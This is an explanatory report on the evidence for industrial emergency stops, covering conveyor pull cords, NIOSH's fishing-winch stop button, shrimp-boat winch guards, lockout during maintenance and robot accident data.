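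Workers may not notice that an emergency stop is broken until they need it, because the machine runs normally without it. After the Tennessee death in which one trip cable was out of reach and the other did not work, NIOSH recommended testing these devices before every shift.

Frequent testing greatly reduces the time a stop stays broken. Suppose a stop breaks once every ten years, at a random moment, and the employer repairs it as soon as a test reveals the fault. With yearly tests, it stays broken for an average of six months, or about 5% of the time. With daily tests, the average is half a day, or about 0.01% of the time. Testing could have revealed the faults in Tennessee and at the tile company, but it would not have helped the Massachusetts labourer, who had no stop nearby.

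### What pull cords change on conveyors

A pull cord lets people stop a conveyor from anywhere along the belt. After the scrapyard death, NIOSH recommended a cord or a series of buttons. After two later conveyor deaths in Massachusetts, in 2002 and 2005, NIOSH and Massachusetts FACE suggested that manufacturers consider fitting cords.

A cord can shorten how long the belt keeps pulling, from the minute or more that it may take to fetch help to a few seconds, but it usually can't stop the belt from drawing in a hand. A belt moving at 1 metre per second, for example, draws in 60 cm of arm in 0.6 seconds, and a busy worker needs 1 to 2 seconds to respond.

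People who fall onto a belt may have more time. If a person lands 10 metres from the end of a belt moving at 1 metre per second, they or a colleague have about 10 seconds to pull a cord before they reach the end. *MNM Fatal 2014-12*, a report by the US mine safety regulator, MSHA, describes the death of a 20-year-old who fell onto a moving conveyor while unloading sand from a rail car. MSHA blamed the company for not fitting emergency stops, railings or both. Railings would have been the better choice because they can prevent the fall, rather than relying on someone who has just fallen to find a cord.

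The trade magazine Machine Design has published several accounts by an engineer who investigates six to ten conveyor accidents a year. *Don't make these conveyor safety mistakes, part 2 of 3* describes a contractor who was sweeping around a conveyor when it started without warning. The engineer criticised the lack of lockout training and of a start-up warning, and called for a fixed guard to keep people out of the space near the tail pulley. If a guard was impossible, he wanted a stop cable or button that a trapped person could use. *Lockout/Tagout and Emergency Stops Missing in Grain-Conveyor Injury* describes an accident involving two workers, one of whom was hurt. The engineer concluded that the other worker could have stopped the conveyor sooner and limited the injury if there had been a stop near its head.

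A cord has to be on the side where people get caught. In the Tennessee accident, one cable ran about 16 inches (41 cm) above a roller, but the operator had to bend or crawl under that roller to remove waste material, so the cable was close to him but the machine was in between. Massachusetts FACE suggested surrounding all accessible sections of a conveyor with cords, which people on either side could reach, but not necessarily anyone underneath. A cord also has to be tight enough to work with a short pull, because someone with a trapped arm may not be able to pull it far.

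Even a well-placed cord may not help someone who cannot use their hands. Machine Design's *Don't make these conveyor-safety mistakes, Part 1 of 3* (2010) describes a man who was replacing a grease fitting when a conveyor's tail pulley caught both his hands. A colleague could have pulled a cord for him. To stop the belt himself, he would have needed a control he could push with his body, like the body bar on a rubber mill.

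A cord might also have made little difference in a 2020 accident at a compost plant in Washington State, where a conveyor caught an operator's head, left arm and shoulder. The emergency stop was about 70 feet (21 metres) away, but the conveyor stopped without anyone pressing it. Washington State FACE's *Compost Plant Operator Caught in Rotating Conveyor Belt* (2022) found that the motor drew too much current once the man was caught, which tripped its protective switch. His assistant heard the conveyor stop about 30 seconds after the man had walked towards it. The switch tripped only because his body had jammed the conveyor, which was too late to prevent the fatal injury.

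### What a stop achieves once someone is caught

Stopping a machine that has caught someone can limit the injury, but it doesn't release the person. In several of these accidents, rescuers had to take the machine apart or cut through it.

The same was true in a British case that the timber trade magazine TTJ reported. A conveyor at a sawmill trapped an operator's arm between its belt and a roller. Other staff came at once, but they had to cut the belt to release him, and he suffered nerve damage.

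| Machine | How rescuers released the person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead conveyor, Kentucky | Cut the chain after 30 workers had failed to loosen it by pulling | Died that evening |
| Compost conveyor, Washington | Cut his clothing and the belt, and broke a tool handle pressed against his throat | Died after nine days |
| Scrapyard conveyor, Massachusetts | Amputated the rest of his arm | Died the same day |
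| Laminating machine, Tennessee | Took a roller apart | Died |
| Tread scrap machine, Oklahoma | Took part of the machine apart | Died |
| Hydraulic beam, Wisconsin | Cut the hydraulic line | Died |
| Sawmill conveyor, Britain | Cut the belt | Survived with nerve damage |

Most of the people in the table died, but FACE investigates only deaths, so the table can't be used to estimate the usual chance of survival. It does show why the European Commission requires some emergency stops to open the trapping point or let people open it. The Kentucky conveyor could not run in reverse. If it could have, the supervisor might have freed the man within seconds, though reversing a machine can also cause further injury.

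Releasing the person quickly is especially important when the machine is keeping them from breathing. The belt in the 2010 account squeezed the man against the pulley so he could breathe out but not in, and he suffocated. Suffocation usually takes minutes, which leaves much more time for a rescue than an amputation does. But stopping the belt would have saved him only if it had relieved enough of the pressure on his chest or someone had then freed him quickly.

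*Accidental Strangulation with Cervical Nerve Root Injury* (Omori, Takeuchi and Yanagawa, 2019) describes a man in Japan who survived such an accident. A soybean milling machine wound up his clothing until it tightened around his neck and chest and he lost consciousness. His co-workers rescued him, and he walked out of the hospital on the sixth day. The paper gives no details of how they stopped the machine, so the case can't be counted as a success for an emergency stop. But it shows that other people can still save someone after the machine has left them unconscious and unable to press a stop.

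Omori and colleagues cite two earlier cases in which women died after a machine caught their clothing, a headscarf in one and a sari in the other. Clothing can stay tight around a person's neck after the machine stops, so rescuers may need to cut it as well as press the stop button. At the compost plant, the supervisor's knife was in a truck 50 feet (15 metres) away, and a second man had to bring another knife to cut the belt.

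### How many machines have a working stop within reach?

*National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2015) reports the largest relevant audit, a US study of 2,632 machines in 221 small metalworking businesses. Insurance safety consultants checked 12 randomly chosen machines in nearly every business. They marked an item as present only if it was in place, gave enough protection and met the applicable standards.

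The businesses averaged 83% for "operational controls and emergency stops". They did worse on guards where the tool meets the workpiece (67%) and better on guards for belts, gears and other power transmission parts (92%).

The 83% is a share of checklist items, including other controls, so the share of machines with a good emergency stop could be higher or lower. Suppose each machine had three items under this heading, one of them the emergency stop, and 17% of all the items were missing or inadequate. That would average 0.51 faulty items per machine, so the share of machines without a good emergency stop could be anywhere from 0%, if all the faulty items were other controls, to 51%, if they were all emergency stops.

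The score is also weak evidence of whether a trapped worker could reach the stop, or whether it would work. A consultant who looks at a button without pressing it won't find a broken wire behind it. Insurers recruited the businesses from among their clients, so the sample was not random.

Older machines had fewer proper safeguards. The combined score for guards, controls and other protective equipment averaged 93% on machines up to ten years old and 71% on those at least 50 years old. Drills, lathes and milling machines tended to be older and less well guarded, which explains part of this gap, but scores also fell with age within most types of machine.

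Earlier studies in Minnesota found larger gaps. *Profile of machine safety in small metal fabrication businesses* reports that 824 machines had on average 55% of the guarding items on the checklists, and none met every critical safety requirement. *A Randomized, Controlled Intervention of Machine Guarding and Related Safety Programs* (Parker, Brosseau and colleagues, 2009), a trial with 40 businesses, found that more than 40% of the devices needed for adequate guarding were missing or inadequate. The paper mentions a missing emergency stop as an example of the faults the researchers reported to owners, but gives no separate count of missing emergency stops.

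Such faults can be hard to correct even with outside help. *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average machine safety score rose only from 73% to 79% among 160 businesses that completed a year of visits and advice. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

There is even less evidence on whether workers can reach the stop. *Occupational hazards in medium and large scale industrial sectors in Sri Lanka* found controls that were hard to reach in 44 of 69 work units (64%) at 25 factories. That figure covers controls of every kind, and a factory might place its emergency stops more carefully than the rest. But workers who struggle to reach the controls they use every day may also be unable to reach an emergency stop with one arm caught in the machine.

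## What happened when emergency stops were put on fishing winches?

In 2005, NIOSH engineers put an emergency stop on a type of fishing winch that had killed two boat captains in Alaska. The button has since helped at least one crew stop a winch before it badly injured a deckhand. But nobody appears to have measured whether it reduces injuries. Few boats have one, so any effect would be hard to see in accident statistics.

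### Two deaths in Alaska

Purse seiners catch salmon and other fish by drawing a large net around a school. A rope called the purse line runs through rings along the bottom of the net, and hauling it in closes the net like a bag. The crew hauls the line by wrapping it around a drum of a capstan winch, usually in the middle of the deck. While people work beside them, the drums keep turning with up to 1,000 foot-pounds (1,360 newton-metres) of torque, enough to lift about 900 kg, assuming a drum 30 cm across.

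*Reducing Commercial Fishing Deck Hazards with Engineering Solutions for Winch Design* (Lincoln, Lucas and colleagues, 2008) describes both deaths. In June 2002, a captain in Prince William Sound reached across the winch, and his raincoat sleeve caught between the line and the drum. He called for help, and two crewmen ran from the stern to the hydraulic controls on the back of the pilot-house. The winch carried him around three times before they could stop it, and he died the next day.

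The winch usually turns at 40 to 60 revolutions per minute, so three turns take 3 to 4.5 seconds. If it was running at that speed, the crewmen were about as fast as anyone could expect, given that they had to cross the deck.

In October 2003, another captain was working alone near Homer, lowering a bag of fish into the hold. The line apparently caught his coat sleeve, and he couldn't reach the controls. Nobody found his body until his wife reported him overdue several days later.

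The controls on these boats are usually 5 to 6 feet (1.5 to 1.8 metres) in front of the winch, out of reach of anyone caught in it. The second captain had no colleague to run to the controls, so only a stop he could press himself would have helped.

### Why NIOSH chose a button

NIOSH's engineers discussed the usual safeguards with boat owners, fishermen and winch manufacturers, and rejected most of them. A guard would get in the way because lines come onto the winch from almost any angle, sometimes onto both drums at once. Coiled ropes or fish falling from the net would set off pressure mats. Rain and spray would interfere with light curtains.

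Lincoln and colleagues note that removing the winch would protect people better than adding an emergency stop. Boats in the European Union don't use this type of winch, and some American owners have given it up too. For boats that still use it, the engineers wanted a stop that a person could operate while being pulled into the winch, without also disabling the rudder.

The first version of the emergency stop went onto the *Lake Bay*, a 17.7-metre boat from Seattle, in June 2005. McKibbin and Woodward (2006) explain in *Development of an Emergency Stop System for a Hydraulic Deck Winch* that the engineers used a waterproof button made for pedestrian crossings. They mounted it on top of the winch, inside a sloping steel ring that lets ropes slide over the button without pressing it.

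Pressing the button closes a valve between the winch's manual control and its hydraulic motor. The valve stops oil from entering or leaving the motor, so the motor can't turn and the drums lock almost instantly.

In the first version, the valve needed electric power to close, because NIOSH wanted the crew to be able to keep fishing if the system's power failed. But the crew would then have had no emergency stop. The later version needs power to keep the valve open, so a power failure stops the winch. McKibbin and Woodward also proposed manual valves that would let the crew bypass the system if it broke down. That could save a day's fishing, but the emergency stop would not work if the crew left the bypass open.

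Restarting the winch was another problem. Fishermen usually leave the manual control open while they work, so resetting the prototype could start the drums turning again, which ISO's standard forbids. NIOSH put the reset button beside the manual control. The person pressing it can see the winch from there and check that the control is in neutral, but a rescuer in a hurry might still forget to check.

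Locking the drums also keeps the person trapped. If the motor's seals are worn, a pull on the line could turn the drums backwards and unwind the victim, according to Lincoln and colleagues. A crew shouldn't count on this, because worn seals also keep the drums from locking firmly.

### How far the drum turns before someone presses the button

The valve closes so quickly that nearly all of the delay is the person's response time. Lincoln and colleagues assumed that a person would respond in less than half a second, during which the drums would turn less than 180°. They thought stopping the drums this soon would be enough to limit serious injury. NIOSH's *Engineering Solutions for Winch Design*, an entry in the institute's database of safety measures, repeats the claim.

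The arithmetic is correct. The number of degrees the drum turns is

**6 × revolutions per minute × response time in seconds.**

At 40 to 60 revolutions per minute, the drum turns 120° to 180° in half a second. The half-second figure is more doubtful, because it is close to the average for volunteers who were expecting a robot to malfunction. The cautious estimate from the same experiment is 1.42 seconds, in which the drum turns about 340° to 510°.

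| Response time | Rotation at 40 rpm | Rotation at 60 rpm | Line wound onto a 30 cm drum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 120° | 180° | 31–47 cm |
| 1 s | 240° | 360° | 63–94 cm |
| 1.42 s | 341° | 511° | 89–134 cm |
| 2 s | 480° | 720° | 126–188 cm |

In the 1 to 2 seconds that a busy worker needs to press the emergency stop, the drum makes between two-thirds of a turn and two full turns. Even half a turn may be too much. On a 30 cm drum, half a turn winds in 47 cm, about the length of a hand and forearm, although slack in a sleeve would give the person slightly more time. Lincoln and colleagues report no tests of how badly half a turn would injure someone, such as tests with a dummy.

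Someone who responds slowly may also be unable to press the button at all. Teske, Victoroff and Bach warn in *Preventing Fishing Fatalities Through Design* that an entanglement can pull workers away from the controls. NIOSH placed the button to suit a right-handed person hauling the purse line from the starboard side, the most common arrangement. After the winch makes most of a turn, that person may be on the far side of it with only one arm free.

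The crew of the *Lake Bay* used the button routinely because it saved them walking to the manual control. The engineers, McKibbin and Woodward, expected that reaching for it would become automatic, and hoped this would make people faster. It seems plausible that practice speeds up the hand movement and perhaps the decision to stop the winch, but it doesn't teach anyone to notice a caught sleeve sooner. A clearer benefit of routine use is that the crew will soon find out if the button is broken.

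### What the first three crews reported

The crew of the *Lake Bay* tested the stop during the salmon seasons from 2005 to 2007, and NIOSH installed it on two other seiners. The captains were enthusiastic and told NIOSH they would recommend it to other fishermen. The button let them stop the winch quickly when something went wrong with the lines. Occasionally someone hit it by accident with a hand or elbow, but resetting it took little time. Nobody on the three boats had used it in an emergency.

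This was to be expected, because winch injuries are rare on any one boat. In *Workplace Injuries Caused by Commercial Fishing Winches*, Victoroff, Case and colleagues (2023) found 34 deck-winch injuries on purse seiners in nearly 21 years of claims to the Alaska Fisherman's Fund, which pays for treatment when fishermen have no other cover. That is about 1.6 a year. If 200 purse seiners fished each year (an assumed number), there was one injury for every 120 or so boat-years. Three boats fishing for three seasons would have had about a 7% chance of an injury without the stop. Close calls and injuries that never led to a claim would make an emergency more likely, but probably not by enough to make this a real test of the stop.

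The evaluation could show whether crews would accept the button and whether it could withstand conditions at sea, but not whether it prevented injuries. Lincoln and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the button "effectively protects workers" by preventing entanglement injuries.

Later papers made equally strong claims. In 2006, McKibbin and Woodward had aimed only to design a system that could reduce injuries. By 2013, *Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries Involving Fishing Vessel Winches* described the button as the most effective way to prevent winch injuries. Lincoln, Woodward and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing fatal winch entanglements in the US southern shrimp fleet*, called it a "proven safety intervention". Both papers cite the 2008 evaluation, and neither describes an emergency in which someone used the button.

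### The rescue on the *Norisle*

The best evidence that the emergency-stop button can work came later, from the *Norisle*, an Alaskan salmon seiner. Its captain, Pat Glaab, tells the story in a NIOSH video, *Fishing Safety Success Story* (2018).

According to Michael Crowley, a former editor at the trade magazine National Fisherman, the crew was hauling in the purse line when it suddenly tightened under a crewman who was walking over it and threw him head first onto the winch. The man operating the hydraulics didn't see this, but Glaab, who was standing by the rail, did and hit the emergency stop. The crew freed the man and carried on fishing.

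*I Reached Over and Hit the E-Stop*, a blog post by the Alaska Marine Safety Education Association, gives a slightly different version, in which the line caught the deckhand and the button kept the winch from pulling him in. In either version, the stop very likely prevented a serious injury. The man at the controls hadn't noticed the danger, and at normal working speed the winch would have made at least another two-thirds of a turn for each second of delay.

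But Glaab was a bystander who happened to be looking in the right direction and had his hands free. His success doesn't show that someone whose arm is already in the winch can press the button, and NIOSH's most important requirement for the design was that they could.

A button on the winch might have helped less in the 2002 accident, because the two crewmen had to run from the stern. The winch was probably 1.5 to 1.8 metres closer to them than the controls were, so running to it at 4 metres per second would have saved about 0.4 seconds. Hitting a button is also quicker than working a hydraulic lever. The time saved might have spared the captain the last turn or so around the drum, but probably not the first. Lincoln and colleagues suggest adding buttons in the wheelhouse or along the sides of the boat, which would give bystanders a better chance of stopping the winch in time.

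One rescue also can't show how often the button works. NIOSH published the story because it ended well, and no one appears to have collected cases in which a crew pressed the button too late or not at all.

### Why few boats have the stop

The stop has been on sale since 2007 for both new and existing winches. Ten years later, a dockside survey in Kodiak, Alaska, found it on only about 2% of purse seiners. Victoroff and Teske (2025), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Adoption of Winch Safety Equipment*, cite this figure from unpublished NIOSH data.

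To find out why, they interviewed 19 people between 2019 and 2021, ten connected with the purse-seine fleet and nine with the southern shrimp fleet. Most were captains or owners. Seventeen considered the winch a major hazard, and at least eight knew someone a winch had maimed or killed.

Twelve people mentioned cost. One fisherman in Washington State thought two or three thousand dollars was reasonable for a safety feature, but would rather put four to six thousand towards refrigeration. The emergency stop isn't compulsory, so it also competes for money with life rafts and other equipment that the Coast Guard checks.

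Installation was another obstacle because it required new hydraulic pipes, holes through a bulkhead for the wiring, and space for the valve. One owner had expected a single box but had to fit parts all over the boat.

A few fishermen doubted that a person caught in the winch could press an emergency stop in time. One thought the button would make the winch only slightly safer. Another knew a man whose rain gear had caught in the winch from behind, and wasn't sure the man could have reached around to a button. These doubts are reasonable, given how far the drum turns in a second. Both fishermen eventually installed one. The first had won a kit in a raffle and received a subsidy for the installation, and the second's wife had told him to buy one when they were at a trade show.

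A programme that refunded part of the cost of the stop did not persuade every owner to install one. One of its administrators said that the two owners whose installation was also subsidised went ahead at once. The interviews probably overstate fishermen's support for the stop, because Victoroff and Teske found many participants through professional contacts, including some who had tested NIOSH equipment.

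Many captains manage the danger by letting only experienced people run the winch, or by running it themselves, but experienced people are still injured and killed. Both of the men who died in Alaska in 2002 and 2003 were captains. In the southern shrimp fleet, winches injured 34 people whose jobs are known, and 15 of them were captains. Of the 20 whose work histories are known, nine had at least 21 years of experience. Experience may still reduce the risk, because captains may spend more time at the winch than their crews do.

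Too few stops are in use to tell from injury figures whether they work. If 2% of purse seiners had one and it prevented every deck-winch injury on those boats, the Alaska fund would receive about one fewer claim every 30 years. More than half of the winch injuries that Victoroff and colleagues could classify involved anchor winches, which this stop doesn't control.

NIOSH's database contains three winch deaths in Alaska from 2000 to 2017. Two were presumably the captains' deaths, which leaves one in the 14 years after 2003. The programme can't explain the difference, because only about 2% of boats had the device.

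### Shrimp boats in the Gulf of Mexico

NIOSH took a different approach in the southern US shrimp fleet. Winches there injured 35 people between 2000 and 2011, eight of them fatally. In 14 cases, the winch first caught loose clothing, such as a sleeve or glove.

Among the injured, people who were alone on the vessel were 5.8 times as likely to die as the others (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 15.9). Those who were alone on deck were 4 times as likely to die (1.2 to 13.6). A colleague can stop the winch, but can also give first aid and call for help, and the shrimp-fleet study can't separate these benefits. The ratios may also overstate the danger of being alone, because many less severe injuries go unreported and fishermen working alone may report a smaller share of them than crews do.

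Only two of the eight people who died had injuries that nobody could have survived. A quicker stop or better first aid might have saved the other six. Two people who were alone died because winch cables compressed their chests. Locking the drum would not have loosened the cables, so a stop would have had to work early.

The button from Alaska didn't suit these boats' main winches, which wind the cables of the trawl nets onto drums. The boat's engine usually drives the winches mechanically, so there is no hydraulic flow for the button to block. Replacing them with hydraulic winches would cost too much for most owners.

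Shrimp boats also have a smaller electric winch for the try-net, a net the crew hauls in every 20 to 30 minutes to sample the catch. The winch's controls are usually on the roof above, where a person caught in the winch can't reach them. NIOSH designed an "auxiliary stop" for it, with one or two bumper switches, each 10 to 12 inches (25 to 30 cm) long, on the winch's frame. A push of about 10 pounds (4.5 kg) anywhere along a switch cuts the power. The switches are at about knee height, so people can press them even if both hands are caught.

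The auxiliary stop doesn't brake the drum, however, so the drum coasts to a halt. NIOSH's 2015 fact sheet *Timeline* describes the device as an interim measure until a system that stops the drum immediately is available.

NIOSH tested an emergency stop for winches on three fishing boats between 2013 and 2015. The circuit worked as intended, but some switches failed intermittently, and the engineers couldn't tell whether salt water, poor manufacturing or worn winches caused the failures. No company sold the device at the time of Victoroff and Teske's study.

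For the main winches, NIOSH concentrated on guards. These are easier to fit on these boats than on a purse seiner, where lines approach the winch from many directions. After a survey of 103 boats in Louisiana and Mississippi, NIOSH commissioned designs for the three most common winch models. The first prototypes had aluminium connectors that soon failed because their screws corroded, so the second versions used stainless steel. Crews liked the curved rails on one model because they could hold on to them in rough seas.

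In October 2024, another shrimp fisherman died in a winch in Texas, and the Coast Guard strongly recommended both guards and auxiliary stops. NIOSH published free instructions for building and installing one of its guards the same year. In 2026, Teske and colleagues promoted these guards to protect workers without relying solely on training and procedures. Many shrimp boats have someone aboard who can weld, so owners may find a guard easier to add than a purse-seine stop. But winches vary so much between boats that most guards will need some adapting.

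Teske and colleagues write that the guards reduced the risk of injury and death, but they give no injury figures. The case for guarding the drums is still strong, because drums caused seven of the eight deaths from 2000 to 2011. The drums caused only 15 of the 31 injuries for which the part of the winch is known. The other 16 happened at the catheads, the spools at the ends of the winch shaft. Workers wrap ropes by hand around the turning catheads, so a guard can't completely enclose them.

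## How much do emergency stops protect people during maintenance and robot programming?

Emergency stops probably give little protection during maintenance. People who repair, clean or unjam a machine often have a hand or their whole body in the danger zone, so they have almost no time to press a stop button if the machine starts. Lockout protects them better because it keeps the machine from starting. For work that requires the machine to move, such as programming a robot, an enabling device is better than a button alone, although nobody seems to have tested how startled people use one.

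### How many serious injuries happen during maintenance?

There seems to be no reliable figure for machines in general. In Quebec, the available data did not separate maintenance accidents from production accidents, according to *Comparative analysis of machine accidents in the maintenance and production phase*, a project description by IRSST, the province's research institute for safety at work. IRSST adds that several studies found that maintenance accidents had much more serious consequences.

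*Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts* summarises one of the larger samples, from Charpentier (2005), which covers 457 accidents with automated machines in a French database spanning 20 years. Workers were adjusting, repairing, cleaning, testing or inspecting in 31% of the accidents, and operating the machine in 36%. The 31% may be too low, because the summary lists no category for clearing jams, and some jam-clearing accidents may be counted under operation or supervision.

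The French figure also doesn't show how dangerous maintenance is per hour. If such jobs took up a tenth of workers' time near these machines, the injury rate during them would be about four times as high as during other work. If they took up a third, the rate would be slightly lower than during other work.

*Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) reports that 7.6 per 100,000 US installation, maintenance and repair workers died at work in 2005, compared with 2.9 per 100,000 production workers. Contact with objects and equipment caused 27% of the maintenance workers' deaths and 38% of the production workers' deaths, or about 2.1 and 1.1 deaths per 100,000. Maintenance workers were therefore nearly twice as likely to die this way. The comparison is rough because the category includes falling objects, and production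 workers also clean and unjam machines.

The main part of the study is the analysis of 592 OSHA fatality investigations that Parker cited. Bulzacchelli and colleagues read OSHA's summaries of these incidents, which killed 624 people in US manufacturing between 1984 and 1997. The sample shows which jobs people were doing, but because the researchers found the incidents by searching for the keyword "lockout", it can't show what share of all machine deaths happens during maintenance.

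| What the worker was doing | Share of fatal incidents |
|---|---|
| Repairing | 18.1% |
| Cleaning | 16.9% |
| Installing or taking apart equipment | 12.5% |
| Clearing jams | 11.2% |
| Troubleshooting, testing or inspecting | 10.3% |
| Routine maintenance, such as oiling | 6.3% |
| Adjusting | 5.4% |
| Operating the equipment | 3.2% |
| Other or unknown | 16.2% |

Of the victims whose occupation OSHA recorded, 31% were maintenance and repair workers and 30% were operators or production workers. Training only maintenance staff would therefore miss many of the people at risk.

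Emergency stops could have prevented at most 63% of the deaths in the sample, those in which equipment or other objects caught or struck the victim. Electric current killed another 26%, and chemicals, extreme temperatures, falls or suffocation killed 10%.

### When a machine starts with someone inside

A typical accident goes like this:

1. A machine jams or needs cleaning. A worker stops it with the ordinary control and opens a guard.
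2. The worker reaches or climbs in. The control panel, with the emergency stop on it, is now behind them.
3. The machine starts. A colleague may have started it without knowing that anyone was inside, or the worker may have set off the next part of its cycle by freeing the jam or touching a sensor.
4. A moving part hits or catches the worker, who can't reach the panel.

An interlock on the guard should prevent step 3, but it may be missing, broken or bypassed, or the job may require power.

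The worker is already close to the dangerous part, so there is very little time to stop it before an injury. If a hand is 10 cm from a part that starts moving toward it at 50 cm per second, the part reaches it in 0.2 seconds. Volunteers in the robot experiments needed longer than that to respond, even when they had been warned and had a hand on the button.

A colleague at the control panel could reach the emergency stop at once, but that colleague may have just started the machine and would think everything was going as planned until somebody shouted.

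In one case that Bulzacchelli and colleagues reviewed, a man was cleaning a ribbon blender, an industrial mixer, when a supervisor switched it on from a remote control panel. The supervisor couldn't see him and assumed that a micro switch on the mixer was open, which would presumably have kept it from starting. The blades killed the man. A stop button next to the supervisor would not have helped until he knew something was wrong.

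Korean investigators have found similar sequences at workplaces that several companies share. Won, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms Analysis for Fatal Accident Types Caused by Multiple Processes*, counted 426 deaths from 2016 to 2020 in which one job interfered with another. In 107 of these deaths (25%), machinery or equipment caught the person. The yearly number of deaths of this type rose from 20 in 2016 to 29 in 2020.

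Won and colleagues then traced the course of 61 accidents of all types that the reports described in enough detail. In one, a subcontractor's worker was maintaining or cleaning the main contractor's machine when it suddenly started. In another, the contractor's operator thought an inspection was over and started the machine while the subcontractor's worker was still in it. A third worker was replacing a sensor on top of an injection moulding machine when someone moved an overhead crane.

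The researchers don't say how many of the 107 people were doing maintenance, or whether anyone pressed an emergency stop. To prevent such deaths, they recommend scheduling the jobs at different times, telling the operator when the work is finished and posting a watchman. These measures would help, but the operator who started the machine too early believed that the work was finished. A padlock on the power switch would still have prevented him from starting it.

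### Why a pressed emergency stop is not lockout

Workers could press the emergency stop before they reach into a machine. This is safer than using only the ordinary stop button, because someone would have to reset the emergency stop and then give a separate start command to restart the machine. But anyone at the panel can do both, and a colleague who finds the button pressed in may think somebody left it that way after an earlier stoppage.

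With lockout, the worker puts a lock on the switch or valve that supplies the machine's energy, and normally keeps the key. The US rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, became mandatory in 1989. According to Bulzacchelli and colleagues, it requires employers to have procedures for shutting the machine down, isolating, blocking or releasing its energy, applying locks or tags, and checking that the energy is under control. An emergency stop does only the first of these steps, shutting the machine down.

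The machine may still contain dangerous energy after someone presses the emergency stop. Wires can stay live, cylinders can stay under pressure, and raised parts can fall. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts* describes a Swedish study of 76 accidents in automated production at 21 workplaces, which identified leftover energy and inertia as reasons safeguards failed to stop all movement. The hydraulic beam in the Wisconsin accident is another example.

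Locking the emergency stop button solves only part of the problem. Nix (2011), a Canadian machine safety consultant, recalls in *Myth busting* that emergency stops with locking devices were fairly common 15 to 20 years earlier. The lock kept other people from resetting the stop, but the button still only sent a signal to the machine's control system, so the machine could start if that system failed.

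Nix writes that no current standard accepts push buttons as a way to isolate energy. The Canadian lockout standard he quotes requires a mechanical device that "physically prevents the transmission or release of energy", such as a circuit breaker, a disconnect switch or a valve, and explicitly excludes push buttons.

No one appears to have counted accidents in which someone used an emergency stop instead of lockout. The clearest example is probably in OSHA's die-machine report, where a man reached for the emergency stop and pressed the jog button instead. Under a lockout procedure, he would have isolated the power and checked that the machine couldn't move before he put his hand in.

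The supervisor in the blender accident made the same kind of mistake with a different device, relying on a switch in the control circuit. Such switches can also fail. *Analysis and prevention* cites four Swiss accidents caused by failed interlocking switches on guards, including one death during the cleaning of a mixer.

*Special Topics in Safety Management*, a summary of NIOSH investigations in the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor, covers 185 deaths during installation, maintenance, service or repair over 25 years. In 142 (77%), a failure to cut off, block or release all the energy was a factor. In 31 (17%), the problem was that nobody had locked or tagged the controls after cutting the power. A worker who relies on a pressed emergency stop takes the same risk as those 31 people, and may also be exposed to live wires or pressurised cylinders.

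#### How strong is the evidence for lockout?

In 403 of OSHA's 592 fatal incidents, workers definitely or probably hadn't tried to lock out the machine. In 31 they tried but made a mistake, and in seven they followed energy control procedures but a mechanical failure led to the death. The remaining 151 summaries were unclear. *Analysis and prevention* concludes from the small number of failed attempts that lockout works when people use it properly.

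The conclusion is plausible, but as with bypassed guards, proving it would require a comparison with jobs that ended safely. Someone had tried lockout or other energy controls in about 9% of the incidents, excluding unclear cases. If workers try these controls in half of all such jobs, deaths were about 11 times as common when nobody tried them, but if workers try them in only 9% of jobs, deaths were equally common either way. The keyword search may also have favoured cases in which an inspector blamed the lack of lockout.

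The US lockout rule also didn't visibly change how these deaths happen. Workers had definitely not tried lockout in 59.6% of the incidents before 1990 and in 57.2% afterwards. Many employers may have ignored the rule. But the percentages could also be this similar if the rule worked, because if more people used lockout and survived, the remaining deaths would still be mainly cases in which workers hadn't used it. The better argument for lockout is that a machine without energy can't start.

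Lockout takes time. At the factory that Helander and Karwan visited, a welding robot was cleaned about 30 times a day, so locking it out for each cleaning would take about an hour a day if locking it out and restoring its power took two minutes each time. The factory had no lockout procedure, safety gates or floor mats for the robots. For such short jobs, a gate with an interlock would be more realistic than a padlock because it takes no extra work. Pressing the out-of-reach emergency stop before every cleaning would be better than nothing, but the operator would have to trust others not to reset it.

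### Robot accidents

A robot that is standing still may be about to move, a danger that most other machines don't have. Helander and Karwan list five reasons why a robot may stop, from a Japanese study. Someone may have pressed the emergency stop or paused the robot, it may have broken down, its program may be waiting for a signal, or it may have finished its work. Even experienced operators find it hard to tell which has happened and when they can safely approach.

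In another of Nagamachi's experiments, a robot dropped a part under its arm and paused for up to four seconds. Students judged it completely safe to pick up the part during pauses of three or four seconds, however fast the robot moved. Nagamachi thought that even these pauses would be unsafe in a real factory and that people should switch the robot off. Workers might have been warier, but the experiment suggests that people may not think to use the emergency stop when a robot has already stopped by itself.

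#### Early studies

In a 1977 Japanese survey cited by Collins, 33% of robot injuries involved programming. Unexpected robot movements caused half of these, and faults in machines working with the robot caused the other half. An emergency stop on the programmer's teach pendant would help with the machine faults only if it also stopped those machines. Collins doesn't say how many injuries the survey covered.

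In a Swedish study of 36 accidents, 13 (36%) happened during programming, maintenance or start-up. But 28 of the 36 involved manual manipulators, which workers used mainly to move material, so Helander and Karwan doubted how far the results applied to robots.

An earlier Swedish study found 15 accidents with 270 robots over two and a half years, or one for every 45 robot-years. Industrial presses, previously considered the most dangerous machines, had one for every 50 machine-years. Japanese researchers concluded from this and their own study of 18 near-accidents that robots had a significantly higher accident rate than other machines, but the Swedish study had too few accidents to support that. The true rate for robots could easily have been anywhere between one every 27 and one every 80 robot-years.

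Later studies also found that few robot accidents happen during normal production. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) quotes a study in which only about 20% of accidents happened while the robot was running automatically without disturbance. Most happened when the robot moved unexpectedly towards a worker inside its working area. In *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis* (2012), Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues found that robot accidents in Japan most often happened because people had entered the working area for maintenance or inspection. The paper's summary gives no percentage.

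#### Deaths and injuries in the United States

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths, about 1.6 a year. Layne searched the descriptions in a national register for words such as "robot" because the register has no code for robots. In 32 cases (78%), a robot moving under its own power hit or touched the victim.

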